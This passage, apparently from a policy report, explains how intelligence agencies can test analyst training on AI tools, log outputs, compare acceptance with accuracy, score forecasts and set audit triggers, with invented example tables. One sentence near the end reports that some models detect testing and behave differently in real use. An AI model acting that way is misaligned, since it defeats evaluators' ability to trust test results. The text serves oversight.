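Attendance figures, satisfaction ratings and trust scores don't show that a course worked. Attendance figures record only who was in the room. Good teaching can even lower satisfaction ratings, since an analyst who has just learned that they miss half the errors may enjoy the day less than one who watched a slick demonstration. Trust scores measure attitudes, and people may trust a tool highly just because it agrees with them, as Raees and Papangelis point out.

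### Testing the course

A better evaluation tests people before the course, after it and again later, compares them with people who have not taken it, and looks at their real work. In this invented example, 80 analysts check machine summaries, and the first course has places for 40. The agency assigns the places by lottery. All 80 analysts take a test in January, built like the one in the needs analysis. The 40 selected analysts take the course in February, and all 80 take a second test a week later and a third in May. The other 40 then take the course. Each test uses new cases of similar difficulty.

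| | January | February | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, trained group | 50% | 72% | 62% |
| Errors caught, waiting group | 51% | 58% | 59% |
| Right outputs accepted, trained group | 88% | 86% | 87% |
| Right outputs accepted, waiting group | 88% | 87% | 88% |

By February, the trained group's share of errors caught had risen by 22 points. The waiting group's had risen by seven without any training, perhaps because the first test was good practice. The course therefore added about 15 points, but without the waiting group the agency would have credited it with all 22. By May, the trained group was 12 points above its starting score and the waiting group was eight above, so the course's effect had shrunk to four points, which could easily be chance with groups of this size. The agency would do better to add short practice sessions than to book a longer course.

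The retest is especially important because there is little research on how fast such skills fade. Raees and Papangelis found that most experiments measure reliance one interaction at a time and few track how it develops.

Drawing lots means some analysts who need the course have to wait, although with only 40 places that would happen anyway. Trained analysts may also pass on what they learned to untrained colleagues, which would make the course look less effective than it is. The agency can prevent this by drawing lots for whole teams, but eight teams of ten provide much less evidence than 80 people assigned individually.

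People also try harder in a test than in their daily work. An evaluator should therefore take a random sample of finished assessments from both groups and trace each model output that a conclusion depends on. The evaluator should check whether the analyst opened the source, whether the reviewer noticed that the judgement depended on a model, and whether the warning about the tool was still there after the private office shortened the text. Software logs make the first check easy, but an analyst can open a source without reading it, so the evaluator should also ask a few analysts to talk through a recent decision.

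There are too few ministers for a trial like this. Instead, the secretariat can use its briefing records to count how often somebody asked about a tool's performance before ministers acted on its output. A rise from two decisions in ten to six in ten would be encouraging, though with so few decisions it could also happen by chance.

### Recording what happened to each output

Evaluation of a course ends after a few months, but tools and their users keep changing. An agency therefore needs a continuing record of which output somebody used, for what, what they did with it and what proved true. An entry could look like this:

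| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Output | Ship classifier, version 4.2: "stopped over the cable", stated confidence 93% |
| Use | Supports the main judgement on sabotage |
| Analyst's first answer | Did not stop (60% sure) |
| Action | Checked the full track, then rejected the output |
| What proved true | Did not stop, according to a coastguard log three weeks later |

Analysts need to record only the outputs their conclusions depend on and a random sample of the rest. Recording every output would use up the time the tool saves. At two minutes an entry, an analyst who handles 60 outputs a day would spend two hours recording them.

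The last field is the hardest to fill in fairly because agencies tend to investigate the outputs they accept. If an analyst accepts a flag on a ship, a patrol goes to look and finds out whether the flag was right, but nobody checks a flag the analyst rejects. The record therefore fills up with false alarms that analysts accepted and contains almost no correct warnings that they rejected, so analysts appear to trust the tool too much even when they trust it too little. To avoid this, somebody has to investigate a random sample of the rejected outputs as well. That person should not know what the analyst decided and should not use the same tool to check the outputs.

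### Comparing acceptance with accuracy

Once the record has enough entries, the agency can compare how often a tool is right with how often analysts accept its outputs. It should do this separately for each task and each level of the tool's stated confidence. The table below uses invented data for 400 outputs, 100 in each row.

| Task | Tool's stated confidence | Tool right | Analysts accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected |
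|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 90% or more | 96 | 95 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 96 |
| Translation | Below 90% | 90 | 55 | 1 of 10 | 36 of 90 |
| Ship classifier | 90% or more | 60 | 90 | 34 of 40 | 4 of 60 |
| Ship classifier | Below 90% | 50 | 50 | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

Analysts made the wrong choice on 130 of the 400 outputs. A manager who saw only the totals would miss this and think that reliance matched reliability almost perfectly, because the tools were right 74% of the time and analysts accepted 72.5% of the outputs.

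The second row shows under-reliance. Analysts discard translations with lower confidence scores, although nine in ten of those translations are right. The third row shows over-reliance. Analysts trust the ship classifier's confidence scores of 90% or more, but only 60% of those classifications are right. The simplest remedy is to correct the score or print the measured 60% accuracy beside it.

In the fourth row, the two rates are equal but the result is still bad. Analysts accepted half of the right outputs and half of the wrong ones, as they would have by tossing a coin. The last two columns are therefore more useful than the two before them.

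### Scoring probabilities

Many judgements are probabilities, which an analyst can't simply mark right or wrong. The analyst can score them with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

For example, an analyst gives each of five vessels a 60% chance of stopping over a cable. After reading the AI's output, the analyst raises all five to 80%. Four of the vessels stop. At 80%, each of those four scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and the fifth scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The average is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) ÷ 5 = 0.16. The same calculation at 60% gives 0.20, so the AI's output improved the forecasts. If the analyst had instead raised all five to 100%, the average would have been 0.20 again, and the analyst would have become more confident without becoming more accurate.

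An agency can make this comparison whenever analysts record a probability before and after they see an output, though it needs far more than five forecasts. It should not use the score to rank desks, because a desk with easy questions will score well without much skill.

### Six years of Canadian forecasts

Few agencies score their analysts' forecasts, but one Canadian office has shown that it is possible. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which serves the centre of the Canadian government. Barnes, who ran their division, gave each verbal term a numerical probability, such as nine in ten for "almost certain". Analysts noted these numbers on internal drafts, but readers of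 the finished reports saw only the words.

Two experts from outside the division then worked out what had happened in each case. Both examined the same 50 forecasts as a check and agreed on 90% of them.

The forecasts were very good. About 94% of them pointed in the right direction, and their average Brier score was 0.074. A forecaster who gave every event the same probability, equal to the overall rate of such events, would have scored 0.240.

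The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The median forecast was about 11 points too cautious on questions that experts rated harder and four points too cautious on easier ones. This is unusual, because people are usually more overconfident on hard questions. Analysts were also more cautious on the questions that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes think that analysts hedge to protect themselves when they must defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and readers.

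They also tried correcting the forecasts by making them more extreme, such as by changing 75% to 90% and 90% to certainty. This reduced the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often events happened from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the correction. Regular readers may also have learned to make the adjustment themselves, and would then be adjusting forecasts that had already been corrected.

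The study did not involve AI, and its analysts chose which forecasts to make. It also left out forecasts with unclear outcomes or with words too vague to convert into numbers. Including the forecasts with unclear outcomes, with partial credit, raised the Brier score to 0.090, and counting the vague forecasts as 50% raised it to 0.097, both still good scores. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, again found high accuracy and underconfidence in a longer programme of Canadian research. They also found that forecasts lose a good deal of accuracy when readers interpret the verbal terms in their own way.

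A course urging these analysts to be more careful would probably have made their forecasts worse, and few managers would have guessed that without six years of records.

Scoring forecasts took little equipment, but it did take someone's time. The public data set, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026), records seven things for each forecast: the analyst's experience, the difficulty, the importance, the time window, the probability, the outcome and the Brier score. Mandel, writing in Policy Options, says that intelligence organisations hardly ever go back to see how their forecasts turned out, and finds this unsurprising given how long it takes. He contrasts outcome accountability, which means checking whether a forecast was right, with process accountability, which means checking whether the analyst followed the rules. The US analytic standards are an example of process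 accountability.

### Judgements whose truth nobody learns

Only about 60% of the 3,881 judgements in the Canadian reports were plain forecasts. Another 15% were conditional, such as what a government would do if it lost an election, and 25% were explanations of why something had happened. Even among the forecasts with numbers, a fifth had no clear outcome, usually because the wording was too imprecise.

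An agency can often check the AI's part in an explanation, even though it can't score the explanation itself. For example, it may never learn who ordered an act of sabotage, but it can ask a linguist today whether the model translated the intercepted order correctly. Analysts can also write down what they would expect to see if their explanation were right, such as further payments to the ship's owner by March, and score those predictions instead.

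The quality of the reasoning still has to be judged, and people disagree about that more than they might expect. In *Better Together*, 15 trained raters used the criteria of the US analytic standards to assess 64 reports on hypothetical problems. A single rater's scores were unreliable, but the combined scores of several raters had good to excellent reliability. The paper recommends at least three raters per product. One supervisor's opinion of how sensibly an analyst used a model is therefore weak evidence, and a full review takes several people's time. Even if three raters agree that the reasoning is sound, the conclusion may be false, since sound reasoning from a mistranslated call can lead to a wrong answer.

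The agency should keep unresolved judgements in the record and mark them "unknown". If it drops them, its accuracy figures will cover only the questions that were easy to settle.

### What a clean audit proves

A tool that is wrong 3% of the time has about a one in 20 chance of making no errors in an audit of 100 outputs (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so a clean audit of that size does not prove that a tool is safe. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule. If nothing has gone wrong in n cases, and n is more than 30, the true rate of adverse events could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

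| Outputs checked, no errors found | True error rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 3% error rate means 300 mistakes a month on a tool that processes 10,000 messages a month. The rule holds only if the auditors chose the outputs at random from the material on which the agency now uses the tool. A hundred error-free translations of news reports are weak evidence of how accurately the tool translates telephone calls.

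Auditors have to restart their count of checked outputs whenever the model changes. If the supplier updates it every month and the auditors can check 100 outputs a month, they can never rule out an error rate of 3%, however good the tool is. To get round this, they can run the old and new versions on the same material and check the outputs that differ. A yes-or-no classifier may change its answer on only a few hundred of 10,000 items, and the earlier evidence still applies to the rest. The method works less well for summaries, because two versions will almost never write the same sentence.

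### Accreditation and local testing

Trainers need examples of a tool's real mistakes, and briefers need its error rate on material like today's. Neither group is likely to have time to collect this information, but the accreditation programme and the local testing that Hughes and colleagues recommend could supply it.

The programme would check that AI systems used in intelligence meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and have a record of known bias. PHIA would help write the requirements, and technical experts from the agencies and the rest of government would test the systems. The programme would also accredit each organisation's process for testing systems on its own problems. One official in the study's exercise wanted "authoritative statements on the potential strengths and limitations of particular models".

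Accreditation under the national programme might establish that a ship classifier is hard to tamper with and that its makers tested it properly. Only a local test could show that its confident outputs are right 60% of the time in the North Sea in January, and a minister's briefer needs that information more.

Private companies supply many of these systems and know things about them that the government does not. CETaS (2024) offers a system card, a structured form covering a system's legal position, supply chain and performance, among other things. Trainers could turn the known weaknesses on the card into exercises. According to a government summary, *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, the approach needs expertise from several disciplines and a lot of staff capacity, and suppliers may be reluctant to share everything. An empty box on the card would be worth mentioning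 in a briefing.

In September 2024, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) began a pilot to accredit AI models for geospatial intelligence by evaluating how a programme develops and tests them (NGA, 2024). By May 2026, the agency was inviting companies to put computer vision models through a 90-day process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). That is fast by government standards, but a model updated monthly would be three versions further on by the end. Accrediting the maker's testing process and giving each new version a quick local test would cope better with frequent updates.

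Governments may not have enough testers. In the 2026 survey of American practitioners by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, some respondents complained of chronic under-investment in testing and said that the government had no independent way to verify AI systems before relying on them. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure capacity, but most respondents had worked in government. British research supports their complaint. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) reports that both supply and demand for assurance services are limited. An agency with only a few testers should start with the tools behind the judgements on which its conclusions most depend.

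Some current models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently in real use, so good test results are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem.

### Who keeps the record and who acts on it

At NGA, one person has had most of these responsibilities. When NGA appointed Mark Munsell as its chief AI officer, it gave him oversight of the inventory of AI projects, the accreditation pilot and the responsible AI training. With one person overseeing both testing and training, faults that testers find can be added to the course within days. But Munsell also kept his job as head of the data and digital innovation directorate, which ran AI development, and anyone who holds both posts has to decide whether their own directorate's products are good enough.

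The record should belong to somebody who neither builds the tools nor runs the courses, since it will sometimes show that one or the other has failed. In Britain, the natural owner is the body that produces the assessment, because it is already accountable for the AI methods behind its judgements. The agencies that operate the tools would supply version numbers and error rates, analysts would record what they did, and independent testers would investigate the random samples. PHIA could set a common format so that bodies using the same tool can pool their results, which would help compensate for small samples.

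The owner should agree in advance which results will trigger action and whom that action will involve. Otherwise, people will argue about whether each bad result counts.

| What the record shows | Response |
|---|---|
| Analysts catch fewer errors, and the tool has not changed | Short practice sessions for the people affected |
| Analysts reject more right outputs | Show them the current error rates, and drop warnings about faults that no longer exist |
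| The tool's stated confidence no longer matches its results | Correct or remove the score |
| The supplier changes the model | Retest before anyone uses it for a load-bearing judgement |
| Errors on one task exceed the agreed limit | Suspend the tool for that task |
| Errors exceed the limit and experts can't spot them either | Withdraw the tool for that task, since training won't help |

The triggers have to allow for chance. Suppose the limit is an error rate of 5% and testers check 100 outputs each month. If they suspend the tool at six errors, they will often suspend one that is within the limit. If they wait for ten, a tool with an error rate of exactly 5% will reach the trigger in only about 3% of months, and one whose error rate has risen to 15% will reach it in about 94%. But a tool with an error rate of 8% may go unnoticed for several months.

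Withdrawing a tool can also do harm. If the tool is wrong 15% of the time and analysts without it are wrong 20% of the time, removing it makes the assessments worse. The owner should compare the tool with whatever would replace it before withdrawing it. The owner may decide to keep it and add a second check on every output.

Suspending a tool deals only with future outputs. The owner should also search the record for earlier judgements that depended on the faulty version, ask analysts to review them, and tell ministers if a judgement they acted on has changed.
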